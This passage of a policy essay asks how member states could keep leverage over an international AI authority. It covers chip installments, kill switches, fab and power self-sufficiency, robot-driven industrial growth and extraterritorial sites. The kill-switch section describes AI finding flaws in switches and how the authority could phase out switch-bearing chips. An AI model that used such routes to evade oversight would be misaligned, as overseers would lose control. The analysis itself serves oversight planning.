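Short mandates also cause problems. Investors would hesitate to spend billions on a building that might lose its legal permission within a year. Each renewal would also give hosts a chance to demand better terms from an authority that had already sunk its money there, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain. A treaty could reduce both problems by requiring annual renewal only for training larger models and granting a longer mandate for running existing ones. Members could still veto the most dangerous work each year without threatening services that hospitals and companies relied on.

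An expired mandate wouldn't physically stop anything, but members could connect it to the codes that keep the chips running. If six founders had to sign each new code, the data centers would stop when the mandate expired.

### Chips in installments

Suppliers can get a similar effect by delivering chips gradually. Suppose the authority needs 100 units of computing power over five years. If members deliver everything at the start and a dispute breaks out 18 months later, they have only repairs and replacements left to withhold. If they deliver five units a quarter, the authority has 30 units by then, and members can still withhold the other 70.

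Limiting spare chips would achieve much less. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, three spares for every 100 chips in use would run out in four months, but after a year without deliveries the authority would still have 94 working chips for every 100 it had been using. Delivering chips in installments therefore gives suppliers leverage mainly over an authority that wants to grow.

Somebody would have to decide whether the authority had earned each shipment. The UN commission wanted to decide when each stage of the atomic plan was complete, but the Soviet Union was usually in the minority there and had little reason to agree. Members of an AI authority would probably argue over this too, because a supplier that judged compliance by itself could always find a reason to delay, while a panel chosen by the authority might approve everything. Small shipments make the argument less dangerous,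 because if either side is wrong about the other, the supplier loses control of only five units or the authority loses only one quarter's growth.

All the suppliers would have to keep to the schedule. If Korean firms delivered memory early, the authority still couldn't use it without processors, but an American company selling it finished chips outside the schedule could defeat the arrangement. A slow schedule would also be risky if rivals outside the treaty were growing quickly, and members might then release chips early for fear of falling behind.

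### When the authority can redesign its own facilities

All these safeguards assume that members understand the authority's equipment at least as well as the authority does, which may not remain true for long. By the time members wanted to use a kill switch, the authority might have AI that was much better than their engineers at finding flaws in the switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Even an obedient AI would pose this danger if the authority's own board asked it to find a way around the switches.

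The treaty could forbid changes to the switches without the consent of six founders, but members would have trouble detecting a violation because a modified chip looks the same from outside. New buildings are easier to police. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that it is far easier to discover an operation that shouldn't exist than to tell whether a lawful one is breaking the rules. The treaty could therefore ban any large data center that members hadn't inspected, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would only have to establish that such a center existed, and one that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

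Members could also have the switches built into the chips at the factory. This is probably the strongest version of the safeguard, because the authority would need new chips regularly and could get them only with switches. But it works only while members control the factories. If the authority made its own chips and replaced its old ones at the usual rate, it would not need to tamper with any switches. Within about four years, most of the chips doing its frontier work could be ones that no member could switch off.

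## Could the authority build its own chip factories and power plants?

Owning a fab would free the authority from TSMC, but the fab would need machines, parts and materials that other companies make. To become self-sufficient, the authority would have to make these itself or stockpile enough of them. No country has become self-sufficient in advanced chips. The most ambitious private attempt is Terafab, a Texas project in which Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX hope to make their own AI chips.

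### Terafab

In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a planned site that would make processors and memory and package them together. Companies in several countries now share this work. Reported costs vary widely because they describe different stages. Musk's first figure was $20 billion, and SpaceX then filed plans for a $55 billion plant in Grimes County that could eventually cost $119 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO confirms direct talks with Elon Musk about Terafab*. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) reports an initial investment of $16.8 billion.

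Terafab aims to add a terawatt of new computing power every year (Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026)). That is nearly a thousand times the computing load of the New Carlisle data center and about twice the average electricity use of the United States. Terafab would start with 100,000 silicon wafers a month, according to The Next Web (2026). The target for 2032 is a million wafers a month, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors, according to a Nikkei report that 张 (2026) cites in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*. All of TSMC's fabs combined can process roughly 1.4 million a month.

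Musk hopes to begin trial production in mid-2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028, a schedule he calls "very aggressive". Experienced manufacturers take three to five years to build an advanced fab, according to *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026), a Chinese account of American press reports. ASML was going to deliver Terafab's first EUV machine in December 2026, but delivery slipped to early 2027 because the building wasn't ready, and the machine may then stand idle. Tesla broke ground on its research fab in April 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. That would put the first test wafers around the start of 2028.

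The way Terafab is trying to save time is better evidence of whether it will work than one late delivery. The project pays Intel for the right to use 14A, Intel's most advanced manufacturing process, and Intel's staff are helping it choose equipment. It also talked to TSMC about a license, but people involved in the talks expected TSMC to want control of any joint work. The team has grown from a few dozen people to nearly 300, many of them from TSMC and Intel. In case Terafab is late, Tesla has discussed having Intel make its chips. Even with a great deal of money and the support of an established chipmaker, Musk still needs other companies' knowledge. An authority would need a similar partner, and the government with jurisdiction over that partner could forbid the partner to help.

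### The queue for EUV machines

Terafab has told ASML that it may want up to 100 EUV machines by 2030. Press reports value such an order at $40 billion, or $400 million per machine. That is the top price of ASML's newest model, High-NA, which prints finer detail (Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026)). The standard "low-NA" machine costs roughly half as much, so a mixed order would cost well under $40 billion.

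Whether Terafab could get 100 machines depends on how many ASML can make, and the published figures conflict. ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to 快科技's *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026). In April 2026 it was aiming for 60 that year and 80 the next. In July, ASML (2026) replaced those targets with a capacity of about 65 low-NA machines for 2026. It planned 30 percent more for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would be about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The 48 for 2025 probably includes a few High-NA machines, since ASML described 65 as a rise of more than 45 percent, which implies fewer than 45 low-NA machines the year before.

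If ASML then stayed at 110 machines a year, it would make about 415 from 2027 to 2030, and Terafab would need almost a quarter of them. By July 2026 ASML had nearly sold out 2027 and had taken many orders for 2028, so most of Terafab's machines would have to come later. According to TradingView's *Key facts*, an automated digest of Reuters reporting, ASML has paused new orders for 2029 and 2030 while it reassesses whether customers will be ready, and it now requires large deposits.

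ASML's chief financial officer said in July that the company's expansion plans took Terafab into account (Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*). In December, people familiar with the company said it had left most of Terafab's demand out of its forecasts because Terafab's plans looked too ambitious. Both accounts could be true if ASML expects to sell Terafab some machines but far fewer than 100.

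The authority would join TSMC, Samsung and Intel in the queue for ASML's machines. If the Dutch government supported the authority, it could press ASML to put the authority first, which would delay the other customers' orders. If the government had doubts, it could leave the authority to wait its turn without banning anything. The wait could delay the authority's chip factory by years, and other members would find it hard to call that an embargo.

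### How small a fab would do?

Terafab's size reflects its owners' hopes for growth. An authority that only wanted to survive an embargo could manage with much less. A wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100. For a rough estimate, suppose that half of them work, each wafer takes 20 EUV exposures, and one machine makes 50,000 exposures a month.

| Purpose | Processor wafers per month | EUV machines |
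|---|---|---|
| Replace the 9% of chips that fail each year at a site like Colossus 2 | 275 | 1 |
| Make enough new chips for another Colossus 2 every year | 3,100 | 2 |
| Meet Terafab's target for 2032 | 300,000 | 120 |

The last figure is close to the 100 machines in Terafab's inquiry, which suggests that the assumptions are reasonable. Memory would need additional capacity. In Terafab's plans, memory takes more than twice as many wafers as the processors, though each wafer needs fewer EUV exposures.

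A small fab isn't proportionally cheap, because it needs dozens of kinds of machine and at least one of each. Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make advanced chips with IBM technology, gives an idea of the effort involved. It broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and showed working test transistors in July 2025, with volume production planned for 2027. By July 2025 the Japanese government had promised it more than $10 billion. Rapidus produced working transistors within two years of breaking ground because IBM shared its research and ASML delivered the EUV machine.

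An authority that could afford MacAskill's trillion-dollar training run could easily pay for a chipmaker like Rapidus. The chips might be expensive and few, but they would keep the authority's existing data centers running, which would greatly weaken any threat to stop chip deliveries. To keep up with rivals whose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the authority would need a fab more like Terafab.

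### What a fab's owner still has to buy

Terafab's staff soon asked the American equipment makers Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, about prices and delivery times (SemiWiki). A company that leaves TSMC therefore stops depending on Taiwan but deals directly with TSMC's suppliers. The authority would still need the cooperation of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and would need some of their supplies to keep arriving after the fab opened.

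In the second quarter of 2026, ASML made €2.8 billion of its €9.3 billion in sales, or 30 percent, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already delivered. That share reflects how much upkeep the machines need. An authority could stockpile parts and train its own repair crews, but ASML's engineers know things about the machines that customers don't.

**Materials.** Photoresist typically keeps for six months to a year, so the authority couldn't stockpile enough to last longer than that. Finding another supplier is more promising. In July 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, Japan began requiring a license for each shipment to South Korea of three chipmaking materials, including EUV photoresist. Samsung bought resist from Belgium, Korean companies started producing purer hydrogen fluoride, and the fabs kept running. But Japan still approved some shipments, so Korea never faced a full embargo.

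Installing chipmaking equipment takes specialists from the companies that made it, and the host state decides whether they may enter. In September 2025, US immigration officers raided a battery factory that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. They detained about 475 people, including more than 300 South Koreans, many of them there to install equipment. Hyundai expected the raid to delay the factory by two or three months. A host state could deliberately obstruct the authority's projects in the same way, though nobody intended the Georgia raid as pressure on South Korea.

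The authority could try to replace these suppliers one at a time. Musk has shown interest in free-electron lasers, which produce light by accelerating electrons and passing them through a row of magnets. One could replace the tin-droplet light source that American and German companies supply for EUV machines. It wouldn't replace the German mirrors, or the Dutch machinery that positions each wafer to within a few atoms. Withholding any one of these parts would still stop the fab from expanding, so the authority would gain little independence from the United States or Germany until it had replaced nearly everything.

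### China's seven years without EUV

China has spent longer than any other country trying to replace advanced chipmaking equipment that other countries refuse to sell. The Dutch government has kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019. China's national chip fund has raised the equivalent of almost $100 billion in three rounds since 2014, and local governments have added more.

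China has made substantial progress but is still well behind the leaders. SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips by 2022, about four years after TSMC. (The numbers are names for generations of the technology, and smaller ones are newer.) In December 2025, as TSMC was starting to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips, the analysis firm TechInsights found that a Huawei phone used a chip made with a more advanced SMIC process. Its transistors were still less densely packed than those made with the 5-nanometer process TSMC had introduced in 2020. In *Terafab*, fernandovd estimates that China is five to ten years behind on processors and probably further behind on lithography.

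SMIC's method of exposing each layer several times on older machines also takes longer and ruins more chips. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that the share of its chips that worked was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later, the paper reported that about 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI processors were usable, up from about 20 percent.

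Even this overstates how much foreign technology China had replaced. SMIC's older lithography machines came mostly from ASML. Huawei's AI chips also relied on a stock of foreign parts. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million processor chips for Huawei through an intermediary. China would have progressed much more slowly if all foreign suppliers had cut it off in 2019.

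In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine using parts from older ASML machines. It produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML reached a comparable stage in 2008, according to fernandovd, and chipmakers began mass production with its machines about eleven years later. China might move faster because it knows the technology works and can study ASML's design. Even so, counting from 2019, its replacement time for EUV would be nine years by the official target and eleven by the later date. Producing reliable machines in large numbers would take longer.

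An international authority would have some advantages over China. It could buy EUV machines before any dispute began and openly hire engineers from ASML and TSMC. But it wouldn't have China's thousands of electronics companies, its universities or its enormous market for ordinary chips, where sales support a fab while its engineers learn to make better ones. With present methods, the authority seems unlikely to build replacements for EUV machines much faster than China.

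Chips from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC are good enough to train large AI models, though they use more electricity and there are fewer of them. An authority with no rivals could keep working for a long time with chips like these. China's experience suggests that suppliers could keep the authority behind a rival for a decade, but couldn't count on stopping its work.

### Symphonie and Ariane

A supplier can also encourage substitution by continuing to deliver, but on terms the customer resents. In the early 1970s France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie. They had planned to launch them on a European rocket, Europa, but it never put a satellite into orbit, so they turned to NASA. The United States agreed on condition that the satellites would be experimental and wouldn't provide a commercial service. As the leading supplier, it was using its leverage to protect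 Intelsat, an international body, from competition.

NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. European governments had already agreed in July 1973 to build another rocket, Ariane. Its supporters argued that the American terms showed why Europe needed its own rocket. France had wanted a launcher long before that and paid for most of Ariane, so the terms probably mainly strengthened an existing ambition.

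Ariane first flew in December 1979 and began regular commercial service in 1984, eleven years after the decision to build it. The United States kept launching European satellites in the meantime. In October 1983 an Ariane carried a satellite for Intelsat, the organization whose business the American conditions had protected.

This case should worry a state that hopes to restrain an AI authority. The United States could see for years that Europe was building Ariane and didn't stop it. Europe always had access to launches in the meantime, so the long replacement time did it little harm. The authority would be in a weaker position than Europe in one respect, because it would need a host state's permission to build a fab, whereas France could launch Ariane from its own territory in French Guiana.

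### Power plants

The authority could generate its own electricity much sooner than it could make its own chips. Getting fuel for the power plants would be harder than building them. The table below uses approximate figures to compare ways to supply about 1,240 megawatts around the clock, enough for a site like New Carlisle.

| | Gas | Nuclear | Solar with batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | One or two years with small generators; often four or more with large turbines, including the wait for delivery | Five to eleven years | About two years for a large desert project |
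| Fuel | 5 to 6 million cubic meters a day | About 30 metric tons a year | None |
| Land | Less than 1 square kilometer | A few square kilometers | More than 100 square kilometers |

Gas is the obvious choice for an authority that needs power quickly, but it provides the least independence. If the host cut off the gas, a large storage tank would keep the site running for about two and a half weeks, and the host could wait until it was empty.

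Nuclear fuel is far easier to store. A ten-year supply would weigh about 300 metric tons and fit in a warehouse. But reactors are slow and expensive to build. The two newest at the Vogtle plant, in the US state of Georgia, took about ten and eleven years and together cost around $35 billion. The first reactor at Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, took almost nine years from the first concrete to commercial operation. China often builds one in five to seven years. The authority would also need a license from the host country, and would have to buy its fuel from one of the few countries that enrich uranium. If it enriched its own uranium, other states would reasonably worry about nuclear weapons as well as AI.

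Solar power needs no fuel deliveries. Masdar, a renewable energy company owned by Abu Dhabi, is building a plant that should provide a constant gigawatt from 5.2 gigawatts of panels and batteries that store 19 gigawatt-hours. It expects to spend about $6 billion and to finish in 2027. Scaled up for New Carlisle, the same design would cost about $7.4 billion, or a fifth of the price of Colossus 2. In a cloudier place, the authority would need many more panels or gas for the worst weeks, or it could pause training when the batteries ran low.

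China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries, so it could block such a plant before construction. It would have little leverage over a finished plant, because panels last 25 years or more and batteries, though shorter-lived, wear out gradually. Solar power would thus take leverage away from gas suppliers and electricity companies, but not from the host's police. A field of panels about twice the size of Manhattan is also impossible to hide and difficult to guard.

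A fab also needs electricity. TSMC uses more than 8 percent of Taiwan's supply, though a fab sized to supply the authority during an embargo would use only a tiny fraction of what TSMC uses.

### Before the project is finished

With present methods, the authority might be able to run one site without fuel deliveries in two or three years, make some of its own chips in about five, and do without ASML in ten or more. During that time it would still depend on the states it wanted independence from, because it would need the host's permits and visas, the members' money, an American or Japanese partner's manufacturing process, and machines from several countries.

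Members would easily notice if the authority started building its own chip factory. SpaceX had to file its plans for Grimes County, and within weeks journalists learned that the Terafab chip project was asking for quotes. By December 2026 newspapers were reporting how many EUV machines it might buy and why the first was late. Its job advertisements, 112 from Tesla and five from SpaceX, were also public. The authority would find secrecy even harder because governments would sit on its board.

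It is less obvious when members should object. Members who wait until a large fab is finished might already have lost much of their leverage. By the rough calculation above, an authority with two working EUV machines, the related equipment and a source of memory could replace its broken chips and add some new ones. A supplier that stopped deliveries after the tenth machine would limit the authority's growth but couldn't force it to shrink. Members worried about an escape should therefore pay more attention to the first two machines, and who will repair them, than to the next twenty.

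Stopping the project would also become more expensive as it went on. If members had already spent $10 billion on a $20 billion fab, a veto would waste that money, and the host would lose thousands of construction jobs.

But members may not want to stop it, because each step would have an ordinary justification. Governments already pay companies to build fabs. Japan covered about 40 percent of the cost of TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, and Germany promised €5 billion toward one in Dresden. The US government bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, so it stands to profit if Terafab becomes a large customer. An authority could truthfully tell its members that it faces a chip shortage, that a war over Taiwan could cut off its supply, and that its own fab might save money over time.

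Suppliers would also have selfish reasons to agree. If the authority built a chip factory, Taiwan would lose its leverage, but the Netherlands would sell the machines and could still withhold repairs. Japan could approve a project to develop another source of EUV light, since this would mostly reduce the leverage of the United States and Germany. Each state might therefore help the authority depend less on the others. By the time the authority set out to replace a state's own product, the other states would have less left to withhold and less reason to help that state.

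Members could look for purchases that make no commercial sense, such as unused spare EUV machines, a photoresist plant that serves a single fab, or repair crews trained to work without the manufacturer. A company that only wanted cheap chips wouldn't pay for these. But an authority that feared a blockade of Taiwan might buy all of them, so members couldn't be sure of its intentions from these purchases alone.

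## Would AI-run industry or sites outside national territory end the dependence?

With present methods, the authority would probably need ten years or more to do without ASML, and it would need other countries' engineers and builders throughout that period. AI that could control robots as skillfully as people use their hands might shorten that period and remove the need for those workers. The authority could also try to end its dependence on host states by moving its data centers to a territory of its own, to the high seas or into orbit.

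### From AI foremen to robot factories

If robots could build more robots, along with the factories and power plants these require, industry could grow without waiting for more workers to be born and trained. Researchers call such growth an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to begin after an intelligence explosion and to proceed more slowly, because building a factory takes longer than copying a program. They divide it into three stages:

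| Stage | What does the physical work | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | People, with AI advising each worker and planning whole factories | A single rise in output, perhaps tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines under AI control | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines that can build larger things | Perhaps doubling in days or weeks |

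The estimate of a tenfold rise combines three rough guesses. Better advice might make workers twice as productive, better management might make firms three times as productive, and people who lose office jobs might double the number of manual workers. An authority at this stage would need more people than before, so states would gain leverage by controlling visas and labor.

That leverage would disappear in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast this stage would proceed by comparing the value American manufacturers add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 the ratio was about one half, so factories would take roughly two years to reproduce themselves. Running them around the clock under better management might reduce this to about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

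Growth would then speed up as manufacturers gained experience. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. The estimate for nanotechnology is based on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, but nobody knows how to build machines that do the same. An authority that had such machines might be able to make almost anything from common materials, but this is the most speculative part of what Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note.

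### A two-industry economy

The most detailed estimate of the second stage uses input-output analysis, which records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. He explained in Scientific American (1951) that it sorts transactions into groups because there are too many to study individually.

Imagine an economy with two industries, one producing fuel and the other machines, in which every machine wears out after a year:

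| To have next year | Fuel used this year | Machines used this year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tons of fuel | 40 tons | 20 |
| 100 machines | 60 tons | 30 |
| Total | 100 tons | 50 |

If this economy starts with 100 tons of fuel and 50 machines, it will have 200 tons and 100 machines a year later. It can keep doubling every year as long as nobody consumes anything. If people consumed a quarter of the output, it would have 150 tons and 75 machines after the first year, so it would grow by half instead of doubling.

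Growth also depends on the starting mix of fuel and machines. With 100 tons of fuel but only 25 machines, the economy could run at only half the scale in the table. After a year it would have 50 machines, twice as many as before, but still only 100 tons of fuel. From then on, both could double every year.

### Binder's estimate

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, did this calculation with US government tables for 402 industries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories, the doubling would still take well under two years. His main assumptions are:

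- AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, at a competitive cost, and can therefore also operate machinery.
- A robot costs about $30,000. If it replaced a worker earning $30 an hour and ran day and night, it would pay for itself in six weeks.
- Industries keep using the production methods of 2017, with no new technology except the AI and robots that replace workers.
- Nearly all output goes into building more capacity. If people consumed half of it, doubling would take about 20 months.

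He finds that tenfold higher costs for robots and computing would make little difference, because these are a small part of what a growing economy has to produce. Giving up fossil fuels would matter more, bringing the doubling time closer to two years.

The start would be slower, as in the fuel-and-machines example, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present American economy to a fully automated one without letting living standards fall. On this route, machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity production takes about four years to double and about two more to double again.

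Electricity supply is slow to expand because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment relative to its output. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes energy as the sector with the tightest bottleneck under current technology. A host state's control of electricity might therefore still give it leverage for several years after robots had removed its leverage over labor.

### From a country to an authority

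Binder's calculation is about a whole country with mines, steelworks, railways and a power grid, but the authority would begin with data centers and perhaps a small chip factory. Being small isn't a serious obstacle by itself, as a simpler model in *The AI industrial explosion part 2* illustrates. In that model, investors divert part of the economy's output every year to build an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13 percent of American GDP, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1 percent.

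A tenth of a percent of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, less than the cost of the Colossus 2 data center. An authority on the trillion-dollar scale MacAskill envisions could afford that many times over. But the automated sector in the model gets goods and services from outside while it is growing. The authority would have to get them from its member states, which could refuse to sell.

The authority might already have enough computing power to control an industrial workforce. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder assumes that one server with eight H100 chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. At that rate, the Colossus 2 data center, with computing power equal to 1.1 million H100s, could direct about 18 million workers, more than the number of people employed in American manufacturing. The true number could be very different, because plausible estimates of the computing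 power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. Still, an authority that could no longer buy AI chips might be able to run a large robot workforce on the chips it already had.

Materials and parts are a bigger problem. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* ignores trade when it calculates the maximum growth rate, so it assumes the economy could make imported parts itself by the usual methods. This may be reasonable for steel or cement, but not for an EUV machine, which the United States would have to learn to make.

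Even tables with hundreds of industries are too coarse to reveal a shortage of one part. The mirrors in an EUV machine, for example, would presumably share a category with binoculars and microscopes. The data on equipment are coarser still. The government reports how much capital industries own for only about 70 broad groups, so Binder gives each detailed industry the average for its group.

Binder discussed this weakness with a reader who thought advanced chips might be the main obstacle to rapid growth. He was skeptical, since chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and investors could spend much more on making them. But he acknowledged that he might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector". Another reader suggested that industry could expand with older chips that can be made without EUV. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's experience supports this,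 although SMIC relied on imported lithography machines.

### Size and coverage

An automated industry could produce an enormous amount without becoming self-sufficient, because it might still be unable to make some of the things it needs.

Suppose the authority's automated industry starts with 1 percent of today's world output and doubles every year. It would reach 4 percent after two years and 128 percent after seven, which is more than the whole world produces now. Suppose it also makes 999 of the 1,000 kinds of parts it needs but buys the last from a single German company. If Germany stopped sales after two years and the authority had no stock of the part, its industry would stop growing at 4 percent of today's world output, despite its 99.9 percent coverage.

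The same thing could happen in the fuel-and-machines economy. Suppose every new machine also needs an imported mirror, and statisticians count mirrors as part of the machinery industry. The table would be unchanged, and output calculated from it would still double every year. But if imports stopped when the country had 150 mirrors in stock, it could make 100 machines in the first year, only 50 of the planned 200 in the second, and none in the third.

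Rapid growth also uses up reserves faster. A stock that would last ten years at the present rate of use would last less than three and a half if use doubled every year, because the first three years would take seven years' worth of supplies and the fourth alone would need eight. If the authority stopped growing, the stock could last the full ten years. A state that withheld a rare part could therefore quickly stop a robot industry from expanding, but the existing factories might keep running for a long time.

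In reply to a similar objection about labor, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since those freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the twentieth. This works because workers can change jobs. But they can't switch to making EUV mirrors unless someone teaches them how, and the people who know how work for Zeiss.

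AI could help the authority rediscover what those people know. The time saved would depend on how much of the work is thinking rather than polishing, measuring and testing. Suppose people would need ten years to replace the mirrors, four for design and six for physical work. If AI made the design ten times as fast and the physical work twice as fast, the project would take 3.4 years. Even if design took no time, the project would still take three years. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the authority would need much better laboratories and workshops as well as better AI.

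Buying help would usually be quicker. The authority could offer ASML its AI in exchange for machines, try to buy the company, or hire away its engineers. ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, and if other developers were close behind, it could threaten to work with them instead. A treaty that banned rival projects would remove that threat, but the Dutch government could still forbid the deal.

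### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers the related question of whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone.

His main argument starts from the idea that AI would let economies turn output into more labor, and labor into more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. If two countries followed the same accelerating path but one started ahead, its lead would keep widening. Davidson considers several objections:

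1. **Trade.** Countries that trade grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose to everyone else combined. A country or bloc would have to start with more than half. He thinks this is possible, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.
2. **Self-sufficiency.** No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading suddenly, it would have to rediscover ASML's technology before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third everywhere. That would leave the American share unchanged, and the United States could avoid much of the damage by reducing trade gradually.
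3. **Copying.** Other countries could steal or imitate the leader's technology. This is the objection he finds most convincing, and he thinks the leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent it.

Losing two-thirds of its output sets an economy that doubles every year back by about 19 months. This helps explain why Davidson isn't much troubled by the second objection. But the 19-month figure holds only if the economy can recover by rebuilding the missing industries or finding ways around them. Until then, some kinds of production might not grow at all.

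The authority would be in a much weaker position than the United States. It would start with a tiny share of world output, more like the single company that Davidson considers in an appendix. That company has $1 trillion of equipment and tries to overtake a world with $400 trillion before rivals catch up with its AI, which would take nine doublings. To succeed in nine months, it would have to double its equipment every month. Davidson would bet against this happening right after AGI, though he has since become less skeptical about the period after an intelligence explosion. At one doubling a year, the company would need nine years, and governments would have plenty of time to intervene.

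Copying would also spread the new industry among the authority's members. Davidson expects AI from the leading country to direct workers in existing factories in places like Germany, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one country. The first robots would then be in Germany and might build the next generation there. If the authority sold its AI in this way, it would earn a lot of money, but its members would own much of the robot industry.

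A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a large head start in AI and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. Members of the authority might still be able to impose such an embargo if they agreed to early enough.

### How soon could robots do the work?

All these estimates count from the point when AI can control robots well enough to replace people. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in 2025 that humanoid robots were much further from human dexterity than their makers claimed. He said companies were training them mainly on video, whereas people rely heavily on touch and have about 17,000 touch sensors in each hand.

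Binder thinks dexterity matters less than this suggests. People who have lost a hand have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material with remotely controlled machines since the 1940s. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, then robots mostly lack good control, which AI could supply. This argument is strong for construction and most factory work, but weaker for assembling an EUV machine, which requires far greater precision and where much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few specialists.

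Economists have also doubted that AI would change the economy so fast. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that it would add about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that reaching such a low figure more or less requires assuming that AI will never get better than it was in 2023. Other economists point out that as machines make goods cheaper, people spend more of their income on services that are hard to automate, which holds back GDP. But factories could still multiply, and the authority's independence would depend on them.

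New technology can spread slowly even when it works. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, about 20 years after the first power stations opened, and did not supply half until around 1920. Owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster, because adding them would be more like hiring skilled people than installing a new kind of engine. An authority that owned its own factories could automate them without waiting for anyone else, as long as the host state allowed it.

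He also argues that regulation would probably only delay an industrial explosion, because the profits would tempt some government to allow it. If one place banned the robots, builders would move to another. The same incentive would help the authority find a host for its factories, but the host couldn't supply parts that only other countries make.

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, says Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder comes close to agreeing in *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, where he writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

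### Leaving national territory

Even a fully automated factory has to be somewhere, and on land a state can send in its police. The authority could look for a site outside ordinary national territory in three places:

| | Ceded district | High seas | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has jurisdiction | The authority, if the host gives up sovereignty | Usually the state whose flag the ship flies | The state that registers the satellite, or perhaps the authority |
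| Source of power | Its own plants or the neighbor's grid | Fuel brought by ship, a reactor, wind or sun | Sunlight |
| What must still arrive | Chips, parts and usually fuel | Chips, parts, food, crew and usually fuel | Replacement satellites |
| Who could most easily stop it | The surrounding state | States with navies | States that control launches |

A state could cede or lease a district to the authority. International bodies have temporarily governed territory before. The League of Nations ran the Saar, a German coal-mining region, from 1920 to 1935, and the United Nations administered East Timor for more than two years before its independence in 2002. Permanent sovereignty would give an AI authority more protection than diplomatic immunity, because the former host's laws would no longer apply there.

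A neighboring state could still close its border with a site outside national territory. The Vatican has been a sovereign state since 1929, but in January 2013 its visitors couldn't pay by card because Italy's central bank had refused to authorize the bank that handled the payments. Card payments resumed about six weeks later, when a Swiss company took over.

The American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, in Cuba, withstood much worse when Fidel Castro cut off its water in February 1964. The United States sent water by tanker and moved a desalination plant there from California, and by the end of the year the base was making its own water. The United States also dismissed many of the Cubans who commuted to work at the base, so Cuba had less leverage than before. In the cutoff formula, the tankers were a reserve that lasted until the replacement was ready.

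But Guantánamo is on the coast, and the US Navy protected its supply line. An authority would have no navy, and its district might be far inland. A site the size of New Carlisle would need more than 6,000 tons of diesel a day. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, American and British planes brought in an average of about 5,000 tons a day to supply two million people. Solar panels would not need fuel, but they would require a district of more than 100 square kilometers. Members could therefore keep their leverage by offering the authority a small district with no coastline.

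### At sea

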